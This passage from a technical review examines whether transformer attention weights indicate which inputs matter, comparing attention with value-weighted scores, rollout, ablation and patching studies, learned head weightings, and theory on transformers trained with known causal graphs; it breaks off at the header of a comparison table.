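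Their conclusion that post-hoc methods reveal more than attention weights is well supported for this one-layer classifier. It is less clear which post-hoc method to trust for deeper transformers, because replications of the 2019 tests found that the various scores barely agree with one another on DistilBERT.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, most positions give a large share of their attention to a token with little meaning, whatever the text is about. Such a token is called an attention sink. It is usually the first token in models that generate text from left to right, and often the separator that marks the end of a passage in BERT. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also lists sinks in vision and multimodal models. A common explanation is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head must still assign all its weight even when no token is relevant.

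*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this explanation for a simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. In a one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero, the attention weight on the first token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. If ordinary tokens kept some of the weight, their value vectors would have to be almost zero to produce an output of zero, and the model could not then recover their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and position.

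Ran-Milo also showed that attention can solve the task without a sink if its weights do not have to sum to 1. The proof covers only this kind of task, but Ran-Milo points to similar heads in real models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code and puts its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text.

A large weight on a sink can therefore mean that the head has almost no effect at that position. Sinks also affect which inputs pass a threshold on raw weights. If the first token has a weight of 0.7, the other inputs share 0.3, and at most one of them can exceed a threshold of 0.15.

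### Adding the value vectors to the score

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring the length of the vector that each input adds to the output, $\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\|$, where $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after the head's final learned matrix has transformed it. In the example with A, B and C, these lengths are 0.007, 0.2 and 0.3, which rank the inputs in the same order as the effects of removing them.

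When BERT processed 992 extracts from Wikipedia, separators had very large attention weights but short value vectors. The correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary words and other tokens. The product of weight and value was small for separators, which fits earlier evidence that changing BERT's attention to them hardly affects its predictions. BERT also gave common words shorter value vectors than rare ones, while its attention weights had almost no correlation with word frequency (0.06).

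Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether attention in a German-to-English translation model could match each English word to its German source. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. Two standard word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. People made the reference alignments, so the test measures agreement with human judgement and is only indirect evidence of what the translation depended on.

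The length of a vector does not reveal its direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Contribution Weights*, the June 2026 paper, adds direction. Let $o_i$ now be the combined output of all the heads in a layer. The contribution weight of input $j$ through one head is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

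The cosine is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. Contribution weights add up to 1 over all inputs and heads, but individual weights can be negative or larger than 1. In the one-head example, they are −0.08 for A, −2.15 for B and 3.23 for C. The weights for B and C are this large because B and C nearly cancel.

The paper compared four measures: the attention weight, the weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. Each token's score was the average of the measure over all later positions. The experiment removed growing shares of either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens by setting their value vectors to zero in every layer. It measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts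 text less well, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, contribution weights gave the best results in all four models at every removal rate. Removing the tokens they ranked highest did the most damage, and removing those they ranked lowest did the least. Raw attention weights did worst. Of the successive refinements, adding direction brought the largest gain. The order was similar on educational web text. On question-answering tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy for longer when contribution weights decided which tokens to remove. (The paper plots all these results as curves, without giving the values.)

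It does give figures for how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where 1 would be all of it:

| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length of value vector | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

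Even without the first token, attention weights explain less than half the variation in contribution weights. But these figures compare parts of a formula with its result, so they measure only how far attention weights are from contribution weights. Only the removal tests show which of the two is closer to functional importance.

The first token received an average attention weight of 0.708 in LLaMA-3.1-8B but contributed only 0.142. The paper prints the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, with a weight of 0.632 and a contribution of 0.243.

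The main removal tests left the attention sinks in place, which favours contribution weights. When the experiment allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. A token whose removal breaks the model is functionally important by the usual definition, so attention ranked these tokens correctly. *Contribution Weights* instead treats the result as a failure of attention, because the tokens ranked highest were meaningless. Excluding sinks from removal is reasonable if the aim is to find the words whose meaning matters.

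The paper itself provides evidence that sinks affect the model's output. Their value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, so they cancel part of the combined contribution of many tokens with small weights. Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in most layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B steadily raised perplexity. An attention sink can therefore carry little information about the text and still be necessary for the model to work properly.

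### Mixing across layers

Each measure so far covers only one layer, so it leaves out the mixing of words that builds up across layers.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT with gradients. For the vector at each position, they calculated each input word's share of the vector's total sensitivity to the input. The median share from the word at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other word had the largest share at 30% of positions.

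Even so, a linear mapping could identify the original word from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. So a vector can contain enough information to identify its word while depending mostly on the rest of the text. Attention maps are therefore easy to overinterpret, because they label each position with a single word.

Attention rollout attempts to trace the weights back to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W_{att}$. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so they replace the matrix with $0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the input that passes through unchanged. They then multiply the matrices of all the layers. This multiplies the weights along each route from an input word to a position in a later layer, then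 adds up the routes. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow from one end to the other.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. They repeated the gradient comparison on a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews. The table gives average rank correlations.

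| Comparison | Raw weights, first layer | Raw weights, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking out words, verb task | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb task | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, DistilBERT | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout predicts the effect of blanking out words much better than the last layer's raw weights do. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well without any matrix multiplication. In the first layer, each position still holds only its own word. On DistilBERT, all the correlations are so low that the differences hardly matter.

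Multiplying many such matrices also tends to erase the differences between positions. Suppose that, after adjusting for the residual connection, position 1 takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from position 2, while position 2 takes 0.2 from position 1 and 0.8 from itself. After two identical layers, rollout gives word 1 a score of 0.44 at position 1 and 0.28 at position 2. After six layers, the scores are 0.336 and 0.332, so rollout gives nearly the same explanation for both positions.

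In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analysed this convergence and proved that the more alike the rows of a rollout matrix are, the closer the matrix is to one that repeats a single set of scores in every row. In transformers trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry, the rows became more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues point out that rollout leaves out the value vectors, normalisation and feed-forward layers, and they do not offer it as a causal explanation. *LIG* (2026) also criticises rollout for leaving out value vectors and feed-forward layers.

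Rollout also carries attention sinks forward. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that, in six language models including BERT and Llama 3.2-3B, rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in left-to-right models it would favour early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested eight methods by deleting or restoring the highest-scoring inputs of a model that answers questions about images. Rollout ranked between third and sixth on correctly answered questions, depending on the measure.

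### Different weights, identical output

Brunner and colleagues also argued mathematically against reading attention weights as explanations. They proved that, for long enough inputs, each head has infinitely many sets of weights that give exactly the same output. Jain and Wallace had earlier found alternative weights by searching separately for each text.

The proof compares the number of unknowns with the number of equations. A head with $n$ inputs has $n$ weights. If its value vectors have $d_v$ numbers each, keeping the output the same imposes at most $d_v$ equations, and keeping the sum of the weights at 1 imposes one more. If $n > d_v + 1$, there is at least one direction in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in that direction keeps them positive. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so with 512 tokens there are at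 least 447 independent directions. (If some weights are very close to zero, the possible steps may be tiny.)

The three-input example meets the condition because $n = 3$ and $d_v = 1$. Weights of 0.296, 0.504 and 0.200 on A, B and C also give an output of −0.093, even though B now has the largest weight.

Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out, and called the first part effective attention. For BERT inputs of up to 64 tokens, effective attention equals the raw weights. For longer inputs the two differ, and effective attention lacks the large peak on separators that the raw weights have in BERT's middle layers.

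The proof is correct, but it does not show that the head could produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights but not how it calculates them. A head calculates its weights from queries and keys, which in BERT have 64 numbers each. With the keys fixed, the scores of 512 tokens can vary in at most 64 independent ways, so the head may be unable to produce many of the alternatives.

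A more serious limitation is that two sets of weights with the same output can produce different outputs after an intervention. Removing C shifts the output by 0.32 with the original weights and by 0.73 with the alternative weights. Part of the weights cancels out in the output, but only for the current value vectors, and changing an input changes its value vector. Non-uniqueness therefore prevents us from inferring a head's weights from its output, but it doesn't show that the weights are uninformative about the effect of changing an input. The inference is also unnecessary, because anyone with access to the model can read the weights directly. Nor is non-uniqueness the main reason large weights can mislead. They can also mislead in short texts, where the weights may be unique but value vectors can still be close to zero.

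Naim and Asher's own analysis does not support the claim in their 2024 reply that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. They accept that attention weights are not unique for relatively long inputs, and their condition for this, $n > d_v + 1$, is the one Brunner and colleagues had already derived.

Efficient attention, described earlier, uniquely identifies a head's output, but it does not measure importance. In the three-input example, its weights are 0.38, 0.44 and 0.18, and the smallest is on C, the input whose removal has the largest effect.

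Naim and Asher also tried to show that different efficient weights lead to different predictions. They replaced each attention weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$, and the predictions changed. But for a text of 100 words, the new weights add up to 99 instead of 1. Unless they were rescaled, which the description does not mention, the next layer received a vector far outside its normal range. A changed prediction after such a large disturbance is weak evidence that the original weights explained the original prediction. Different efficient weights must give different head outputs, but later layers can still turn those outputs into the same prediction.

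## Comparing attention maps with interventions on trained models

Researchers compare attention maps with the results of removing or patching inputs to find out how far attention weights in trained transformers differ from the inputs' effects on the output.

### A transformer that classifies elliptic curves

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) compared attention maps with interventions on transformers trained to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. Mathematicians already have a good rule of thumb for this number theory problem. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Curves of rank 0 have only finitely many solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions, while curves of rank 1 have infinitely many, all of which come from combining a single solution with a finite set of others.

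The input for each curve is a sequence of 128 numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$, with each $a_n$ divided by $2\sqrt{n}$. For most primes $p$, $a_p$ is $p$ minus the number of pairs $(x, y)$, with $x$ and $y$ from 0 to $p-1$, for which the two sides of the curve's equation leave the same remainder after division by $p$. The values at composite positions add no new information, because the values at primes determine them (for example, $a_{26} = a_2 a_{13}$). The Mestre-Nagao heuristic multiplies each $a_p$ by $\log p / p$, adds up the results and rescales the sum. The rescaled sum tends to be near ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1.

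The 50 two-layer models that Konda trained classified about 99% of test curves correctly. In a representative model, the neuron that best separated the ranks weighted the primes almost exactly as the heuristic does, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

The models make their predictions from a special token at the start of the sequence, so Konda measured how much attention this token gave to each position. For the patching test, Konda ran the representative model on a rank-1 curve and replaced the activation at one position with the activation from a rank-0 curve. An effect of 0 means the output did not change, and an effect of 1 means it matched the rank-0 curve's output. The table shows the average effect over 200 pairs of curves, next to the attention weights from one head in the first layer.

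| Position | Rank by patch effect | Patch effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 5 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 17 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 11 | outside the top ten | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. Patching ranked 13 second but did not place 11 in the top ten. It ranked 31 first, although 31 received almost no attention. A threshold of 0.02 on this head's weights would keep 11 and discard both 31 and 47. The three positions missing from the table, ranked seventh to ninth, are the composites 9, 26 and 25, which also received almost no attention.

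The attention map was accurate for the primes as a group. Across the 50 models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave more attention to prime positions than to composite ones, and in the median model primes received 6.5 times as much. The patching results are broadly consistent with this, since seven of the ten positions ranked highest by patching are prime, compared with 31 of all 128 positions.

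Konda's conclusion that attention weights are "dissociated from causal information flow" is stronger than the evidence supports. The table compares one head's weights with effects that can pass through every head, although Konda notes that 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. The patch effects are also small and close together, and Konda gives no margins of error.

The low rank of 11 is puzzling because its multiplier in the heuristic is about twice that of 31 (0.218 against 0.111). Typical values of $a_p$ grow with $\sqrt{p}$, which reduces the difference, but 11 should still contribute about a sixth more than 31. One possible explanation is that Konda averaged effects that can be positive or negative. If patching position 11 pushes some pairs strongly towards rank 0 and others strongly towards rank 1, the average will be close to zero even though the model depends on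 that position.

Konda also found that the heads' direct contributions account for less than 15% of the variation in the output, and that the second layer's MLP contributes far more. Attention still matters because the prediction comes from the special token, and the MLP at that token can use information from other positions only if the heads have moved it there.

### Learning which heads to trust

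A language model can have a thousand or more attention heads, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead uses ablations to learn how much each head should count. Its method, AT2, scores each "source" in a prompt, such as a sentence or a single token, by its influence on the model's response.

Training starts from a set of prompts and the responses the model gave to them. For each one, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid about half of the sources, chosen at random, from every attention head. They recorded how probable the original response then was, and repeated this 32 times with different random choices. AT2 scores a source $s$ by

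$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ puts on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Each head has one coefficient $\theta_h$, which is the same for every text. The sum of the scores of the visible sources serves as a prediction of how probable the response will be. Training adjusts the coefficients until these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded results. All coefficients start out equal, so AT2 begins as a plain average.

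Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.6 on sentence A and 0.2 on sentence B, and a second head puts 0.1 on A and 0.4 on B. Averaging the two heads favours A, by 0.35 to 0.30. If the ablations show that the first head's attention is a poor guide to influence, the heads' coefficients might become 0.1 and 1. The weighted sums are then 0.16 for A and 0.42 for B.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and on questions about supplied documents, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also used it to trace a reasoning model's final answers back to its intermediate reasoning. They measured how much less probable the response became after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that runs many ablations on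 every new text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. On a question to Phi-3.5-mini about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the answer, while average attention scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest.

Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. Each model needs this training only once, and coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run of the model, whereas methods that ablate each new text need at least 32 runs for similar results.

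Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, learned coefficients predicted the results of ablations with a correlation of 0.72. Average attention reached 0.40, only slightly better than random scores at 0.31. Random scores probably do better than zero because they are all positive, so both the prediction and the true probability tend to rise with the number of visible regions. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

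These results are good evidence that attention weights contain information about functional importance, but extracting it took thousands of interventions. The tests also favour AT2, because they measure the same kind of ablation AT2 was trained on. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that both measures tend to favour methods based on leaving sources out.

AT2 also has limits that more training would not remove. One coefficient per head can discount an unhelpful head, but it cannot correct for value vectors that differ between tokens within a head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that adding separate scores misses interactions between sources, such as two sentences that state the same fact. They also note that attention reflects all the model's candidate outputs. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 will probably attend to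 evidence for both, although it writes only one.

A learned combination can agree with human judgement better than the measured effects it was trained to predict. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a similar combination to predict the effect of removing single passages, using classifiers built from language models. People had marked some of the passages as evidence, and on 20 of 24 models the combination ranked a marked passage first more often than the measured removal effects did.

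This result concerns plausibility, and Cheng and colleagues say they wanted to find relevant evidence rather than whatever influenced the model. In another test, they asked models to check a proposed answer to a financial question and replaced the correct figure with a wrong one or with the letter x. The learned combination still found the marked evidence about as often, while removal effects found it much less often. If the models relied on different passages after the change, a faithful method should have selected different passages too.

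### Treating attention weights as constants

Removing an input changes a head's weights on the other inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) tested whether an attribution method should try to account for this change.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each step among the numbers that produced it. At an attention head, a variant called AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. It then passes the weights' half back through softmax to the queries and keys. Another variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance back through the value vectors. An input with a large weight still receives a larger share, but CP-LRP ignores how the inputs determined the weights.

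You et al. compared both variants with leave-one-out effects in BERT, on the SST and IMDB sentiment datasets. Their deletion score measures how much better removing the lowest-scoring words first preserves the model's output than removing the highest-scoring words first. Higher is better on both measures.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
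|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP (constant weights) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Treating the attention weights as constants more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that words in longer reviews are more strongly correlated with one another. The benefit came mainly from the middle and later layers. AttnLRP does slightly better on the deletion score for SST, so the case for treating the weights as constants depends partly on the measure.

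The likely problem is that AttnLRP estimates the change in the attention weights with a linear approximation, which is only reliable for small changes. You et al. give the example of several inputs with large, similar scores. The attention pattern looks flat, and the approximation gives little indication of what will happen if one input is removed, although the effect may be large. On SST, using this estimate worked worse than not estimating the change in the weights at all.

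AttnLRP's scores can also depend on the order in which a network does its arithmetic. To multiply 2, 3 and 4, a network can start with 2 × 3 or with 3 × 4. The first order gives the three numbers relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, and the second gives 12, 6 and 6. With either order, setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24.

Attention rollout correlated with leave-one-out effects at 0.08 and 0.04, compared with the 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema found on their verb task. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of correlation, so the figures are not directly comparable, but rollout's success on the verb task did not carry over to sentiment classification in BERT.

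### Important heads and important inputs

Removing a whole head tests how much the model depends on that head, regardless of which inputs it attends to. Suppose ten heads all attend strongly to the word "not" and copy the same information from it. Removing one head may change nothing, even though removing the word reverses the answer. If a head instead spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens and the model relies on their average, the head is important even though no single token is.

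Kadem and Zheng review two 2019 studies, by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues, which found that many attention heads could be removed with little loss of performance. Kadem and Zheng add that the ranking of heads changes with the dataset and the performance measure.

An attention sink, such as the first token, can be essential to a model even though most of the heads that attend to it are individually dispensable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing heads that gave most of their attention to the first token consistently had minimal impact. But *Contribution Weights* found that deleting the tokens with the most attention, sinks included, makes language models collapse.

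The shape of an attention pattern can sometimes indicate which part of a model matters. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined models with two attention layers, one that concentrated attention on a few tokens and one that spread it widely. The concentrated layer came first in 31 models and second in 14. In both groups, patching the concentrated layer's output recovered much of the difference between two runs, while patching the other layer recovered almost nothing. This identifies a layer, which is much coarser than identifying an input.

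There is no reliable rule for where the important heads are. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) reports that heads in higher layers usually matter less, but *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the importance of heads varied strikingly between models. The second paper measured a head's importance by how much the model's prediction error rose when the head was switched off. Switching off some heads caused very large errors on a few examples, so the paper used the median over examples to keep the ranking stable. However, a head that is vital for only a few inputs will look unimportant when measured by the median.

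A small effect from removing a head is also ambiguous. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that backup components can take over, so measured importance partly reflects how well the network repairs itself. Patching the same head may still change the output, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026).

### Why a head attends where it does

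Researchers can also try to explain the attention weights themselves by asking what caused a head to attend to a token. This is a separate question from how much that token affects the answer.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looked for the parts of each token's vector that determine where a head attends. They used a standard matrix decomposition to split the matrix that compares queries with keys into channels, then isolated the signals that each channel carries between tokens. These signals have a provable causal effect on the attention pattern, and they used them to trace which components communicate on a particular prompt, with a single run of the model. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) calculates the softmax explicitly and finds much smaller sets of components that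 still determine the attention.

At Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention through features, which are directions in the model's activations that often correspond to recognisable concepts. If the vectors at two positions are sums of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b u_b$, then apart from scaling, the attention score between them is a sum over pairs of features:

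$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, (W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K u_b)$$

The largest terms show which combinations of features drew the head's attention. (The full method also has terms for biases and for the part of each vector that the features miss.)

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attention map shows that the model attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads responded partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed this feature from those heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

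In another test, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of two groups of heads. The heads that respond to matching properties attended less to "banana", the heads that respond to mismatches attended more, and the model's answer changed from yes to no.

The method explains a head's scores but doesn't fully explain its weights, which also depend on the other tokens' scores. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it instead. If so, changing one head's attention at a time will underestimate how much the model depends on attending to that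 token.

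## Transformers trained on data with a known causal graph

In the rain example, the umbrella count was functionally important but was not an environmental cause. To test whether attention weights reveal environmental causes, researchers need to know the true causes, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Some researchers therefore generate artificial sequences from a causal graph they define. In the graph, arrows point to each token from its direct causes, called its parents.

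*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) makes the best theoretical case that attention weights can indicate causes. It proves that after a simplified transformer is trained on sequences generated from a known causal graph, nearly all of a token's attention weight goes to its parent in that graph.

### The task and the simplified transformer

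The graph links positions in the sequence and stays the same throughout training. Each position has at most one parent, which comes earlier in the sequence. For each sequence, the generator draws a new table of probabilities $\pi(s' \mid s)$, the chance that a child is token $s'$ if its parent is token $s$. It samples each child from this table given its parent, and draws parentless tokens from the table's long-run frequencies. The last token is random, and the model has to predict a child of that token.

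The model can estimate the table only from the sequence, so it must identify each position's parent. If the last token is "a", the useful evidence is the tokens at positions whose parent token is also "a".

Two attention layers with one head each can solve the task. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to every position whose copied token matches the last position's own token, and averages the original tokens at those positions. When each position's parent is the one just before it, this circuit is an induction head, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

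For the proof, Nichani and colleagues removed the MLPs and trained only two matrices, which hold the first layer's attention scores between positions and the second layer's attention scores between tokens. The first layer's attention weights therefore depend only on position.

### Why the parent gains weight fastest

Training starts with all the first layer's scores at zero, so each position spreads its weight evenly over itself and the positions before it. Apart from a small error, training then raises the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ if the following quantity is above average for that row:

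$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu_\pi(s_i)}\right] - 1$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the tokens at the two positions, $\mu_\pi(s_i)$ is the overall frequency of token $s_i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tables and sequences. The fraction compares how likely $s_i$ is as a child of $s_j$ with how likely it is in general. So $g_{ij}$ is large if the token at $j$ predicts the token at $i$ as a parent would.

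For the true parent, $g_{ij}$ equals the χ²-mutual information between the parent and child, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when they are independent. It is smaller for every other position because of the data processing inequality. Any information an earlier token carries about the child has to pass through the parent, and each random step loses some of it.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and a child copies its parent's token with probability 0.9. Then $g$ is 0.64 for the parent and 0.51 for the grandparent. If the child instead takes the opposite token with probability 0.9, $g$ is still 0.64 for the parent but −0.51 for the grandparent. The generator draws a new table for each sequence, so training averages over both kinds of rule, which widens the gap between the parent's average $g$ and the grandparent's.

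The lead grows until the parent has almost all the weight. The theorem guarantees that the parent's weight is at least $1 - O(1/T)$ for a sequence of length $T$.

A parentless position has $g = 0$ for every candidate, and its attention weights stay equal. At position 4, for example, positions 1 to 4 each receive 0.25. A threshold of 0.15 would correctly find the parents of other tokens but wrongly select positions 1 to 3 as parents of position 4.

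Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't be used to tell cause from effect. The direction of the arrows comes from the rule that each parent precedes its child in the sequence. Nichani and colleagues note that their procedure for finding parents is a special case of the Chow-Liu algorithm, a 1968 method for building a tree from pairwise dependence. The first layer finds the earlier token that best predicts each child, which in this task is always the cause.

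### Experiments beyond the proof

The experiments trained all the parameters together, a case the proof does not cover. Over 20 random graphs with 20 positions and three possible tokens, the average attention weight on the true parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 between graphs.

Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer with MLPs. Its average attention pattern roughly matched the graph, but on a random graph, positions without parents seemed to attend to the first token, which resembles the attention sinks of language models. Thresholding would add false arrows from the first token to those positions. Raising the threshold would not help if the weights on the first token were as large as those on true parents.

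A single head has difficulty representing several parents because its weights sum to 1. When each token had two or three parents, trained models with one head per parent divided the parents between the heads, although there was no proof that they would. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) later proved this for a different training objective in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*. They warn of "head collapse", in which several heads settle on the same parent and leave other parents with negligible attention. Their objective prevents this by matching each head to a different parent-child relationship. Their model outputs its attention weights instead of predicting tokens, so the proof shows that attention can serve as a graph-learning algorithm, but not that ordinary training produces one.

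### Graphs that change with the context

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reverses this setup by keeping the transition table the same for the whole dataset and changing the graph. Each token after the first has one parent, drawn at random from the tokens before it. The model receives $L$ example sequences that share a graph and must predict another sequence from the same graph.

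They constructed a two-layer transformer that solves this task. Each first-layer head copies the token at the same position in one of the earlier examples. The second layer then gives candidate parent $h'$ of token $h$ the weight

$$\alpha_{hh'} = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(x_h^l \mid x_{h'}^l)\right)}{\sum_{h''<h} \exp\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(x_h^l \mid x_{h''}^l)\right)}$$

where $x_h^l$ is the token at position $h$ in example $l$. This is exactly the probability, by Bayes' rule, that $h'$ is the parent.

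Suppose a child variable copies its parent with probability 0.9 and has two candidate parents, A and B. In three examples, the child matches A every time and B twice. The likelihoods are $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and $0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, which normalize to weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weight of 0.9 is the probability that A is the parent, not a measure of how strongly A influences the child. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore select the candidate that is more likely than not to be the parent, but it has no such clear meaning for most attention weights.

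A second theorem shows that the weight on the true parent tends to 1 as the number of examples grows. It requires that every transition has some minimum probability, that every token is reasonably common at every position, and that children depend on their parents. Wei and colleagues also proved that, under further assumptions, the gradient at the start of training is at least as large for the true parent as for any other candidate, but they did not prove that training reaches the solution described by the theorem.

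In the experiments, the second layer's attention maps visibly but imperfectly matched the graph. With ten examples of ten tokens each, the average of $-\log \alpha$ for the true parent was 0.95, against 0.35 for exact Bayesian inference. These figures correspond to typical weights of about 0.39 and 0.71. Fixing the first layer to the constructed solution brought the results much closer to the Bayesian ones. Standard transformers with MLPs also learned to select parents, on examples of five tokens.

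The construction fails for continuous variables that follow a linear rule with random noise, because the Bayesian score then includes the squared length of the candidate's vector, which this architecture's query-key scores cannot represent. The trained model's loss was 0.44, while that of exact inference was almost zero. This limitation matters for attempts to read causal graphs from attention in simulated physics, where positions and speeds are continuous.

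Suppose the true parent is missing from the sequence, and tokens A and B each copy it with probability 0.9. A then matches B 82% of the time, while an unrelated token matches B half the time. After ten examples, the same formula would typically favour A over the unrelated token by about 1,000 to 1, although changing A would not affect B.

Ordinary language models break most of the conditions behind the two results:

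| Condition | Nichani and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Ordinary language models |
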